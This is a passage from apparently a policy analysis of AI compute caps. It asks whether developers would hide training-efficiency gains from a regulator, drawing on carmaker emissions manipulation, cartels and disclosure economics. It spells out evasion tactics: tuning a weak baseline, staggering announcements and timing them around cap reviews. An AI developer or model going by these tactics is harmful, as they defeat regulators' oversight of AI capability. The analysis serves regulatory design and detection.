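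Two differences suggest that AI developers would have more reason to hide their gains than television makers did. First, anyone can measure how much electricity a television uses, so a manufacturer could hide an efficient design only by not selling it, whereas a developer could hide a more efficient training method and still sell the resulting model. Second, the leading television already meets the standard it creates, so its maker loses some flexibility but can keep selling its best product. Under a compute cap with a full offset, the developer with the best method loses the whole increase in effective compute. If television makers held back efficient designs despite having less reason to, as Amano's estimates suggest, developers would probably hide their gains too.

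### Carmakers and the inflated starting point

Carmakers in the European Union had a chance to loosen a future emissions target by reporting higher emissions for 2021. In 2017 the European Commission proposed that new cars should emit 15% less carbon dioxide (CO2) in 2025 than in 2021. Because the target was a percentage, a higher figure for 2021 would allow higher emissions in 2025. *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* (2018), by the German environmental research organisation Oeko-Institut, says the Commission had unintentionally given manufacturers a huge incentive to report high values.

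A carmaker that reported high emissions would normally risk missing its current target, which was 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre for 2021. But the EU was replacing its old laboratory test, NEDC, with a new one, WLTP. The 95-gram target referred to the old test, and officials would convert it using the ratio of each carmaker's new results to its old ones. The 2025 target would be calculated from results on the new test. Carmakers therefore benefited from low results on the old test and high results on the new one.

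In July 2018 the European Commission's scientists reported signs that carmakers were inflating their emissions values under the new test, WLTP. According to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, they examined 114 sets of data from the new test and found that manufacturers' declared values were on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones. Under the old test, declared values were typically about 4% lower. There was also some evidence that manufacturers had set up cars differently for the two tests. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, reports that they had changed the gear-shift patterns and started the new test with depleted batteries, so that the engine burned more fuel.

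*Documents reveal* gives the example of a car that emits 100 grams per kilometre in a properly run test. Manipulating the test raises the measured value by 5%, to 105, and declaring a value 4.5% above that brings it to about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5 grams, compared with 85 for the same cut from 100. The carmaker could then meet the target by reducing the car's true emissions by only 6.5%.

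AFP's *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (2018) quotes denials from two manufacturers. A Volkswagen spokeswoman ruled out any artificial increase for the group's brands, and a spokesman for PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, said there was "no cheating" there. The average across 114 data sets can't show what any one company did. But the shift from declaring values that were too low to declaring values that were too high is hard to explain as ordinary measurement error, because the values were wrong in whichever direction helped manufacturers at the time.

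Overstating emissions also made cars harder to sell, because many countries tax cars according to their official CO2 figures. Transport & Environment (2018) argues that the carmakers must have colluded, because no company would have accepted this disadvantage alone, but this is only a suspicion. Each company stood to gain from an easier target, and may have decided separately that overstating emissions by a few per cent was worth the higher tax.

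The Commission noticed the problem while its proposal was still being debated. Its industry and climate commissioners sent the evidence to several people, including the member of the European Parliament in charge of the legislation, according to Transport & Environment's *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*. Officials suggested basing future targets on measured values instead of declared ones. In December 2018, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2042* required manufacturers to report measured values for cars registered in 2020, so that officials could calculate the difference between measured and declared values.

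In its 2020 paper *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*, the ICCT, a clean-transport research group, expected these changes to have a noticeable effect on cars approved from 2019 onwards. It also found that public databases still did not distinguish between measured and declared values. This meant that only the regulator could check the carmakers' figures.

A compute cap would also need a starting point, but developers would want to distort it in the opposite direction. Their efficiency gains would be measured against a baseline method, so they would want that method to look as efficient as possible. Suppose the baseline method needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a given capability and a new method needs 3 × 10^24. The true gain is threefold. If the developer carefully tunes its demonstration of the old method so that it needs only 6 × 10^24, the gain appears to be twofold. A regulator that fully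 offsets the apparent gain would then lower a cap of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to 4.5 × 10^24 instead of 3 × 10^24, leaving the developer with 13.5 × 10^24 of effective compute, 50% more than the regulator intended.

This would be harder to catch than the carmakers' behaviour. The Commission could detect a 4.5% discrepancy because its standard test was fairly precise. A regulator whose estimates of AI capability can be wrong by a factor of two would not notice a 50% discrepancy.

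### Agreements to hold back cleaner technology

Carmakers have also worked together to limit how clean their cars were. Diesel cars can reduce nitrogen oxide emissions by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more fluid cleans the exhaust better but empties the AdBlue tank sooner, so a carmaker that wants cleaner cars has to fit a larger tank or ask drivers to refill it more often.

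From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged information about how much AdBlue their cars were assumed to use. According to a letter from the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), this conduct could limit customers' choice and the development of exhaust cleaning beyond the legal requirements. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's antitrust chief, said the companies already had the technology to go beyond those requirements, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

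The Commission fined the Volkswagen group and BMW a total of €875,189,000. Daimler also took part in the cartel but paid nothing because it had told the Commission about it. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) notes that the Commission had never before fined companies solely for agreeing to restrict a technical development. Kramer Levin, another law firm, reports that the Commission reduced the carmakers' fines by 20%. It may have done so because the case was the first of its kind.

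The case shows that three large competitors can limit their use of a better technology for more than five years, but not that they did so to keep future standards loose. The Commission objected to the loss of competition, and the companies may have only wanted to avoid the expense of larger tanks.

An older American case is closer to the ratchet effect, though less certain. Amano recounts that the US Department of Justice accused the three major carmakers of conspiring to slow the development and installation of pollution controls, allegedly in part by doing research jointly and sharing patents. Such sharing can discourage innovation, as in Puller's model. The case, filed in federal court in California, ended in 1969 with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that did not establish whether the accusation was true.

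Carmakers soon had another reason to play down what they could do. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission limits that manufacturers said they could not meet, and a Ford executive warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy". The Environmental Protection Agency eventually extended the deadlines. Two months later, a major manufacturer announced that it would be able to meet the new standards. Amano infers that carmakers presumably had the technology already, and points out that nobody would have believed their complaints if they had been selling cars that met the limits. Alternatively, that manufacturer may have been ahead of the others, or its engineers may have solved the last problems around that time.

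AI developers could use similar arguments. A company that had privately found a threefold efficiency gain could tell the regulator that progress had slowed and that a lower cap would cripple the industry. The carmakers had to keep their best product off the market to be believed, but an AI company could release its best model as long as outsiders could not tell how efficiently it had been trained.

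AI developers in Europe could probably lobby jointly for a lenient way of measuring efficiency. In its letter on the diesel cartel, the European Commission saw no reason to pursue the carmakers for preparing a common position on future emissions laws, as long as they did not use it to coordinate what they sold. An agreement to conceal gains from the regulator would be much riskier, although it would differ from the diesel cartel if the developers kept competing to sell the best models.

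### Targets inside companies

Employers have faced the same problem with their own staff. Workers on piece rates earn a fixed amount per item, and an employer that sees them earning a lot may cut the rate. Bhaskar cites workplace studies by Mathewson (1931), Roy (1952) and Edwards (1979) that document workers restricting their output.

Employers timed workers to find out how fast they could really work. Bhaskar notes that this is of limited use when workers get faster with experience, because the measurements soon go out of date. Regulators would have the same difficulty with training methods that improve every few months. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, instead built a reputation for never cutting its piece rates when it learned how fast people could work, so its workers had no reason to hide faster methods. A regulator could not copy this policy completely without giving up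 the ratcheted cap.

Workers also have less reason to hold back when other employers compete for them, as in the experiment by Charness and colleagues. If compute caps were national, an AI developer might similarly reveal its efficiency to attract offers from other governments with more generous caps. A worldwide cap would remove that possibility.

The most direct evidence against the ratchet effect comes from nine annual surveys of senior managers from 2011 to 2019, which Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) used in *The Ratchet Effect*. Like earlier researchers, they found strong evidence that companies raise a manager's target after a good year. But managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier. Their targets had risen by less than their ability to meet them, so good performance did not count against these managers.

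Matějka and colleagues also used a model to show that the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists. A rising target therefore discourages people only if it rises so far that they would have been better off performing worse.

In terms of a compute cap, these companies behaved as if the pass-through, φ, were below 1, so managers kept part of each gain. This result is of little help to a regulator that wants a full offset. Companies can let managers keep part of a gain because they profit when their managers perform well, whereas the regulator is trying to prevent the improvement in capability.

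The managers' advantage was greater where they had more private information about future performance and where the company could make more credible long-term commitments. One explanation is that these companies let managers keep part of the benefit in exchange for being open. But the surveys measured how difficult the targets seemed to managers, so they can't show directly how much effort anyone held back.

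### When investors are watching too

In most of these cases, the firm or worker mainly had to worry about one audience. An AI developer would want to look inefficient to the regulator but efficient to investors. Companies that ask their government for protection from imports face a similar conflict. They need to show that foreign competition is harming them, so low profits help their case, but investors prefer high profits.

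*Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) found that managers of American companies lowered their reported profits while the US International Trade Commission was investigating import relief. They did this through accruals, which are accounting entries for income and costs that do not match the cash received or paid that year. Managers have some freedom in deciding these entries, so Jones estimated the part that normal business did not explain and used it to measure how far managers had lowered profits.

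The same thing happened when companies were under investigation for breaking competition law, where high profits can look like a sign of monopoly. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* found that these companies' discretionary accruals were lower during the investigation years. Discretionary accruals stayed the same over that period in a comparison group of companies that weren't under investigation, so a general change in the economy is unlikely to be the cause.

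Neither result shows how much the investors mattered. The best evidence on that comes from European companies that accused foreign competitors of selling goods too cheaply. Godsell, Welker and Zhang, in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found that companies understated their profits less if they were also raising money by issuing shares or borrowing. Similarly, an article from the Smith School of Business reports that private companies understated their profits more than public ones, which have to consider their share price.

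This is close to the conflict that a ratcheted cap would create. Investors made companies less willing to look weak, but some still did so. How much the companies understated also depended on what they expected the authorities to do. Godsell and colleagues found more understatement when the accused country bought a lot of exports from the company's home country. The accused country could retaliate, so the company presumably thought it needed a stronger case.

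The comparison has limits, because a company publishes only one profit figure. If it lowers that figure for the trade authorities, its investors see the lower figure too. An AI developer can show investors its test results and revenue without stating its training efficiency, so it might satisfy them while telling the regulator very little. Investors might also guess why a developer under a cap disclosed so little, and not hold it against the company.

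A company that uses accruals to lower its profit this year generally reports more profit later as a result, and it needs to look weak only until the investigation ends. A developer under a compute cap, however, would have to keep hiding its efficiency gain for as long as it wanted to benefit from it.

Investors sometimes reward companies for delaying good news. *Firm Innovation and the Ratchet Effect Among Consumer Packaged Goods Firms* found that some companies selling everyday household products delayed new products so they could introduce more innovations each year than the year before. Public companies did this more often than private ones, and the stock market rewarded them for it. But the delays significantly slowed sales growth in the years when companies used this strategy.

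A developer could release news of an efficiency gain in the same way. Suppose it finds a threefold gain and uses it at once, but announces it as three yearly improvements of 1.44-fold. Under a full offset, a cap of 9 × 10^24 FLOP falls to about 6.2, then 4.3, then 3 × 10^24. The developer's effective compute is 18.7 × 10^24 after the first announcement, 13 × 10^24 after the second, and returns to 9 × 10^24 only after the third. Investors hear about steady progress, and for two years the developer has more effective compute than the regulator intended. Pressure from investors would eventually lead it to disclose the whole gain, but too late for the cap to work as planned.

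### How far the cases carry over

The cases differ most in what it cost to hide a gain.

| Case | Did good results tighten the target? | Could firms hide a gain and still benefit from it? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese televisions | Yes, by rule | No, they had to keep the product off the market | Held back when competitors were few or had similar costs, according to Amano's model |
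| EU tests of car emissions | Yes, under the proposed percentage cut | Yes, the cars stayed the same | Declared emissions 4.5% above the measured values on average |
| German diesel cars | Not by any fixed rule | No, they had to sell less clean cars | Coordinated for more than five years |
| Senior managers | Yes, but only partly | Not measured | Found later targets easier after good results |
| Companies seeking import relief | No, they faced a single decision | Yes, apart from the effect on investors | Understated profits, but less when raising money |

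Firms seem to have given up a better product mainly under special conditions, such as weak competition or an agreement with their rivals. They were more willing to change a reported number when they could keep the benefit. A developer that hides an efficiency gain from the regulator while using it also keeps the benefit. The cases therefore suggest that developers would use good methods secretly more often than they would leave them unused.

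Regulators found small distortions in the car tests, which fits Laffont and Tirole's prediction that firms will look slightly less able than they are. These distortions were still enough to undo more than half of the proposed 15% cut. AI developers would have more to gain from distortion than carmakers did. If a tighter cap fully offset a threefold efficiency gain, a developer would lose two-thirds of its effective compute, which may give it reason to distort more than carmakers did.

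We can't tell from this evidence how many developers would hide their gains. Researchers and regulators mostly study concealment that someone has noticed, so successful concealment is missing from the record. Honest reporting is also easy to miss because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. The survey of managers is valuable partly because it did not begin with a suspected case.

The largest difference between carmakers and AI developers may be the role of governments. European and American authorities had their own reasons to stop carmakers from polluting. Under an international compute cap, a government might benefit if a developer in its own country secretly had better AI than its rivals abroad. That government could then be slow to look for hidden efficiency gains, or could help conceal them.

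## Which incentive is stronger, and for which developers?

A developer that finds an efficiency gain has to choose between keeping a higher cap and impressing investors, customers and recruits. Economists and accounting researchers have long studied a similar choice, in which a firm decides whether to publish private information. They start from the idea that firms tend to publish good news voluntarily.

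### Why good news tends to come out

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The salesman can withhold facts but can't misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can check. Milgrom proves that if the buyer always acts on what he learns, the salesman reveals everything that matters, including the bad news. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

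Suppose investors know that each developer's newest training method adds between nothing and $10 billion to the company's value, with every amount equally likely. If all the developers stay silent, investors credit each with the average, $5 billion. A developer whose method is worth $8 billion can gain $3 billion by proving it. Once every developer with a method worth more than $5 billion has proved it, the remaining methods are worth $2.5 billion on average, so developers whose methods are worth more than that prove it too. This continues until investors take silence to mean that the method is worthless.

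The argument requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom calls the second assumption extreme, because the buyer must be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Investors in AI companies can't do that, because a developer that hasn't finished testing a method looks the same to them as one that got disappointing results.

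Milgrom also has regulated firms in mind, and the argument works in reverse for a regulator enforcing a compute cap. If the regulator assumed that silent developers had large efficiency gains, developers with small gains would hurry to prove that their gains were small. But they would have to show that they had no better method in reserve, which is much harder than demonstrating a good one. In a variation of the model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a regulator with time for only three comparisons might receive the three in which the new method saved the least compute.

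### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that firms may withhold information if disclosing it costs them something. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises the result by saying that a manager publishes news above a certain threshold and withholds the rest. If disclosure costs $2 billion in the example above, the threshold is $4 billion. A developer with a $4 billion method has $2 billion left after paying to disclose, which equals the average value of the developers that stay silent.

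A higher cost raises the threshold, and in this example nobody discloses once the cost reaches $5 billion. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) also cites Verrecchia's later result that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it harms the firm more. A developer would therefore be more tempted to announce a gain measured in a full-sized training run than one extrapolated from small models.

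If disclosure has a fixed cost, developers will still disclose their best news. Under a ratcheted cap, though, the cost of disclosure rises with the size of the gain. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies a similar case, in which firms with more private information also face a higher cost of disclosing it.

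Suppose disclosure costs a fixed share of the method's value. If the share is 40%, the developer with the best method keeps $6 billion by disclosing it, compared with $5 billion if everyone stays silent, so it discloses and the others follow as before. If the share is 60%, the outcome depends on how investors interpret silence. The developer with the best method would keep only $4 billion by disclosing, so everyone stays silent. But if investors already took silence to mean that a developer had no gain, every developer would disclose, since keeping 40% of the method's value is better than nothing. Under a ratcheted cap, investors would know that a silent developer might be protecting something valuable.

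### When investors and the regulator hear the same message

Publishing good news can also help a firm's opponents. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) finds that whether a firm benefits from hiding or sharing information depends on how firms compete and what they know.

*Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) considers a firm whose financing contract is visible to both investors and a competitor. A contract that reveals good prospects may please investors but provoke the competitor. The paper finds that the reasonable outcomes are those that maximise the firm's expected profit before it pays its investors, averaged over good and bad news. Firms with good news and firms with bad news therefore often choose the same contract, so nobody learns anything from it.

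Roughly speaking, investors pay what the firm is worth on average. If contracts revealed the firm's prospects, it would get better terms when they were good and worse terms when they were bad, and the gains and losses would cancel out. The effects of the competitor's response may not cancel out, so they determine whether the firm does better when contracts reveal its prospects or when they don't.

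Under a ratcheted cap, disclosure hurts a developer through the regulator's response rather than a competitor's. Suppose a developer is equally likely to find a fourfold efficiency gain or none. If all developers always disclosed what they found, its valuation would rise if it found the gain and fall if it didn't, but its cap would fall in the first case without rising in the second. It would therefore do better on average if all developers kept quiet. This assumes that the regulator lowers the cap only when it has evidence of a gain. If the regulator instead lowered the cap by its best guess whenever developers were silent, much of the advantage of keeping quiet would disappear.

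Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, finds that a firm never discloses everything if it faces both a hostile opponent and a fixed disclosure cost. Some evidence suggests that real firms behave this way. *Multiple Audiences and Corporate Disclosure* counted the items of information that firms published in a year and found fewer when firms faced a powerful union or the threat of lawsuits from large outside shareholders. The effect was stronger for commercially sensitive information. This fits Jones's finding that companies lowered their reported profits during import investigations.

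A developer might try to tell investors about a gain privately, but the information can leak. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company gave some financial details at an investor event. Reuters also published several details from the filing before the company did. A figure for training efficiency would interest fewer reporters, so it might stay private for longer.

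### A break-even rule

A simple formula can compare the two incentives. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose each doubling of effective compute is worth v dollars a year to a developer. An efficiency gain of g provides log2(g) doublings, and the lower cap takes back a share φ of them. By hiding the gain, the developer keeps that share for the detection lag, L, measured in years:

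value of hiding = φ × v × log2(g) × L

The developer advertises the gain if the benefit of doing so, B, is larger than the value of hiding it. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so with a full offset, v at $1 billion and a lag of one year, hiding it is worth $2 billion. If the regulator would find out within three months anyway, hiding it is worth only $0.5 billion. The table gives the value of hiding other gains, still with a full offset and v at $1 billion.

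| Efficiency gain | Hidden for 3 months | Hidden for 1 year | Hidden for 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | $0.07 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.79 billion |
| 2× | $0.25 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 4× | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| 10× | $0.8 billion | $3.3 billion | $10 billion |

Hiding a small gain can be worth more than hiding a large one, because the small gain takes longer to detect. Tests would reveal a fourfold gain soon after the developer released a model, while a 1.2-fold gain might go unnoticed for years. Hiding the 1.2-fold gain for three years is worth $0.79 billion, more than hiding the fourfold gain for three months. The small gain would also make a much less impressive announcement.

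B should include only the additional benefit of disclosing the gain. A developer can sell a better model and publish its test results without saying how efficiently it was trained, so B excludes the revenue from that model. Investors would know that a full offset would soon cancel the extra capability. They might still value the developer's lead over its rivals and its cheaper training runs, but a higher φ would probably reduce B while raising the value of hiding the gain.

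The rule leaves out penalties, discounting and rivals' responses. A penalty would make hiding less attractive. Discounting makes little difference over short periods. At 10% a year, hiding a fourfold gain for three years is worth about $5.2 billion instead of $6 billion. Rivals matter more because disclosing only the size of a gain lowers their effective compute too, so the developer keeps its relative lead. If half of v came from being ahead of rivals, hiding would be worth half the amount in the table.

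The rule also assumes that the regulator lowers the cap as soon as it learns of a gain, and that the cap already restricts the developer. A developer that can't afford a training run as large as the cap allows may lose nothing when the cap falls.

### How the balance differs between developers

The table below gives rough judgements of each term, assuming a full offset. The evidence is better for some developers than for others.

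| Developer | Value of a doubling (v) | Detection lag (L) | Benefit of advertising (B) | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed developer | High | Months for a large gain, perhaps years for a small one | Low | Hide, especially small gains |
| Challenger seeking funds | Near zero if it trains well below the cap | Medium | High | Advertise the size |
| Developer that releases its weights | Usually lower | Short | High for methods | Publish most gains |
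| State-backed developer | High | Long if its government helps | Low, apart from prestige | Hide |
| Developer about to list its shares | High | Months | High for a short time | Uncertain |

For a leading closed developer, a value of $1 billion per doubling is probably too low. Thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. A doubling that raised revenue by 1.5% would bring in another $1 billion a year, though not all of it would be profit. The company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, by thezvi's count. This shows how much money depends on having competitive models, but it doesn't measure the value of better training, because much of the spending will go to serving customers.

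A compute cap could make efficiency even more valuable to these companies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) finds that efficiency gains let more developers reach a given level of capability, but also let each developer do more with its compute. The developers that invest most in compute can therefore stay ahead. Under a cap, they could no longer stay ahead by paying for a larger training run, so they would depend more on better methods.

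If current patterns continue, the developers with the most to gain from hiding efficient methods will often be the ones that discover them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models.

A challenger has more to gain from publicity because it needs to convince investors that it can compete with richer companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Since a challenger can hardly outspend the leader at that scale, it can promise investors that it will use their money better. Such a claim can attract a lot of attention, as DeepSeek's did.

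Whether the challenger loses anything by advertising depends on the level of the cap. Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP, as in Aguirre's example. At MIRI's rough price, a run of that size costs about a billion dollars. A challenger that can afford only 10^26 FLOP finds a fourfold efficiency gain and discloses its size. The cap falls to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still more than the challenger can use, while rivals at the old cap lose three-quarters of their effective compute. The challenger gets publicity and weakens its competitors without losing any compute it could have used. Under a cap of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a run costs only about nine million dollars, so most challengers would train at the limit and have to weigh the same drawbacks of disclosure as the leader.

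A developer that releases its weights can't hide as much. Outsiders can study the design and test the model for as long as they like, which shortens L, although they can't confirm how much data it was trained on. The developer also gains more from advertising, since it relies on other people to adopt its models and may use publications to recruit. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after accounting for purchasing power. A company that pays less may have to offer researchers other rewards, such as the chance to publish.

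Such a developer might still hide some of its methods. Epoch AI estimates that training on a stronger model's output can cut compute requirements several-fold, and reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on Claude's output. If the cap also counted the stronger model's compute, as Aguirre proposes, a developer might publish its design but deny having used another model's output. It might also stop releasing weights. Epoch AI notes that Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently moved towards closed releases.

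The evidence is weakest for state-backed developers. They have less need to impress private investors, and their government may value better AI for military or economic reasons that don't show up in sales. The government may also help keep inspectors away, which would lengthen L. But it might want to publicise a success to show that foreign restrictions have failed. No published case shows how a state-backed developer would weigh these motives under a cap, so the prediction that it would hide its gains rests mostly on reasoning about what governments want.

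A developer about to list its shares has a strong but temporary reason to look efficient. PitchBook (2026), an investment data company, gave capital efficiency a 20% weight when it scored AI businesses for investors in June 2026. Capital efficiency measures what a company achieves with the money it spends, not its training efficiency, but a cheaper training method could improve it.

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's listing could raise as much as $100 billion. If announcing a fourfold gain raised the share price by 2%, the company would receive $2 billion more from a sale of that size, the same amount that hiding the gain for a year is worth in the first example. A much smaller rise might be enough for existing shareholders, because at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 0.13% rise would add about $2 billion to the total value of the shares. But that benefit would last only if the price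 stayed up after investors saw how the lower cap affected profits.

The company could also let investors infer its efficiency from its revenue and test results. PitchBook gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 even though three of the five parts of the score depended on disclosures Anthropic had not yet made. It expected the score to end up between 7.5 and 8.8 after the filing, so it did not treat the missing information as bad news, whereas the buyer in Milgrom's model would have. However, Anthropic had not refused to provide the information, and investors might be more suspicious of a company that had.

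Listing on a stock exchange also changes who learns about a gain, and when. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to the US securities regulator, almost five months before the public version appeared. This procedure lets a government agency read a company's information before investors do. A developer hiding a gain from a cap regulator would want investors to learn about it before the government, but any figure it put in a public filing would also reach the cap regulator.

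### Would competition bring the gains out anyway?

One argument for expecting commercial pressure to make gains public is that AI developers catch up with each other quickly. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months, according to Epoch AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers also change employers and talk to one another. If a secret lasts only a few months, a developer gains little by hiding it and might as well take the credit.

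But these examples involve large advances that anyone could see in the finished product. Smaller improvements in training are easier to keep secret, and they can be worth a lot. In March 2025, Amodei said that many of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of "a few lines of code" (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*). He was asking the US government for help against espionage, so he had reason to emphasise their value, but the figure is plausible. With v at $1 billion and a full offset, hiding a 1.2-fold gain is worth $100 million after less than five months.

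Competition may also spread a method among developers without the regulator learning of it. An engineer who moves to a rival company can take the idea along, but the new employer would also benefit from the higher cap and would have little reason to report the method. Rapid copying therefore shortens the leader's advantage over rivals more reliably than it shortens L. The regulator benefits only if someone who knows about the method has a reason to disclose it, such as a challenger that trains well below the cap or a company that needs publicity.

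Commercial pressure would probably lead developers to disclose many large gains, but many small ones would stay hidden. The hidden gains would still be a serious problem for the cap, because by Amodei's account most gains are small, and several together can match a large one.

### What to look for under a real cap

If this account is right, developers near the cap would make vague claims about efficiency to investors, without giving figures. This tactic fails in Milgrom's model because a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard assumes that it barely meets it. Investors in a capped developer would have another explanation for the vagueness, so they might not draw that conclusion. Researchers could test this by comparing how often developers near the cap and those well below it give precise figures, before and after the rule takes effect. If precise figures became rarer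 in both groups, ordinary commercial secrecy would be the likelier cause.

Under a cap, developers would probably also keep advertising their prices while saying less about how they train their models. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* offers a theory of selective disclosure by managers who hold some information that would reduce the firm's future income if published and some that would not. Under a cap, publishing the size of an efficiency gain would start to reduce future income. Developers already advertise prices and keep methods secret, so seeing the same pattern under a cap would not show that the cap had changed what they disclose. A drop in claims like Meta's tenfold saving, with no similar drop in claims about price, would be useful evidence of a change.

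The timing of announcements could also be revealing. Suppose the regulator revises the cap every 1 January, and a developer starts using a fourfold gain on 1 December. Without an announcement, the regulator would discover the gain the following August and lower the cap the January after that. If the developer announces the gain in December, the cap falls within a month. If it waits until 2 January, the cap falls a year later, on the same date as if it had announced nothing. At $1 billion per doubling, waiting a month saves the developer $2 billion.

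Announcements should therefore cluster just after reviews, if the regulator keeps to its schedule. The pattern would be weaker under MIRI's draft agreement, which lets the director-general change the thresholds immediately in urgent cases. Researchers would also have to account for conference and product launch dates, ideally by comparing the timing of announcements with that in the same months before the cap existed.

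Developers might also announce a gain just before someone else exposes it. With only a month of secrecy left, hiding a fourfold gain is worth about $0.17 billion, so even a modest benefit from publicity would outweigh that. The developer would then appear to be volunteering its gains, although it had already used them in secret for most of the time that secrecy was possible. To detect this, the regulator would need to know when the developer first used the method, which the announcement might not mention.

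## Would a different adjustment rule remove the reason to hide?

A regulator could weaken the incentive to hide efficiency gains by making the cap depend less on what developers disclose, but the cap would then follow real efficiency less closely.

### A schedule set in advance

The simplest alternative is to publish the cap for each of the next several years and keep to it whatever developers discover. If the schedule cuts the cap threefold each year, a developer that announces a fourfold efficiency gain faces the same cap next year as if it had said nothing. By the break-even rule, hiding the gain is worth nothing, so even a small benefit from publicity is enough reason to disclose it.

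The drawback is that the regulator has to guess the pace of progress in advance. The table shows the highest legal effective compute, as a multiple of its starting level, when the cap falls by a factor of three each year.

| True gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 3× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 11 | 37 |
| 60× | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

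If efficiency improves tenfold a year, permitted effective compute grows about 11-fold in two years. If efficiency improves only twofold a year, permitted effective compute falls to about 44% of its starting level over the same period, and developers lose capability that the regulator was willing to allow.

Utility regulators have the same difficulty when they set prices years ahead. *Productivity growth and incentive regulation in Austria's gas distribution* calls the projected rate of productivity growth the critical determinant of a price cap, but finds that regulators generally lack good studies to base it on. In the Austrian data from 2002 to 2013, productivity grew modestly at first and then stopped growing, so a forecast based on the early years would have been slightly too high. The estimates for AI range from threefold to 60-fold a year, so the error could be far larger.

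A fixed schedule would also encourage more efficiency research than a full offset, because each developer would keep the whole benefit of what it finds. If developers also publish their methods, others can build on them. Progress might then be faster than a forecast that would have been accurate under a full offset.

### Why developers have to believe the schedule

The more developers disclose, the harder it is for the regulator to keep its promise. If they disclose everything, the regulator can see that effective compute is 11 times what it intended, and governments will press it to cut the cap at once. Developers that expect this will hide their gains from the start.

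Suppose a developer could hide a fourfold gain for three years, and there is a one-in-four chance that the regulator will soon abandon the schedule and fully offset every gain it knows about. If each doubling is worth $1 billion a year, hiding the gain has an expected value of $1.5 billion, which is still a large incentive but weaker than the $6 billion under a ratcheted cap.

Developers will also press the regulator to relax the schedule if efficiency improves more slowly than the schedule assumes. Like companies seeking protection from imports, they will have a better case if they look weak, so they will have a reason to hide any gains they do make.

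Laffont and Tirole's point that one administration cannot bind the next applies here, and Chile provides an example. According to Raineri, in *Chile's Electricity Rate Debacle Has Lessons for Latin America*, President Sebastián Piñera froze a planned increase in electricity rates after mass protests over transport fares in 2019. He meant the freeze to be short-term, but it lasted for years and was costly. The protests were not about the electricity companies' efficiency, so a schedule can fail for reasons unrelated to the industry it covers. An earlier study, *Post Privatization Renegotiation and Disputes in Chile*, analyses disputes and renegotiations in the same sector since the late 1980s and observes that loopholes in the original design of reforms led regulators to use their discretion and sometimes drew in public officials.

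Even stable governments rarely make long commitments. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (Faure-Grimaud and Reiche, 2003) describes British regulatory contracts as unusually long, though they typically last no more than five to seven years. A treaty might hold for longer if changing it required rivals to agree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto changes to a published schedule, but that veto could also block the correction of an 11-fold error.

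### Cancelling part of a gain

A regulator that wants to keep responding to disclosures could set the pass-through, φ, at 0.5. If developers disclosed threefold gains every year, the cap would fall 1.7-fold a year and effective compute would rise at the same rate, reaching 5.2 times its starting level after three years. If they hid the same gains under a full offset, effective compute would reach 27 times that level.

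Halving the pass-through φ from 1 (a full offset) to 0.5 halves the value of hiding. With a fourfold efficiency gain and a one-year detection lag, hiding is worth $1 billion instead of $2 billion. A developer that expects $1.5 billion from publicity would hide the gain under a full offset but disclose it when φ is 0.5.

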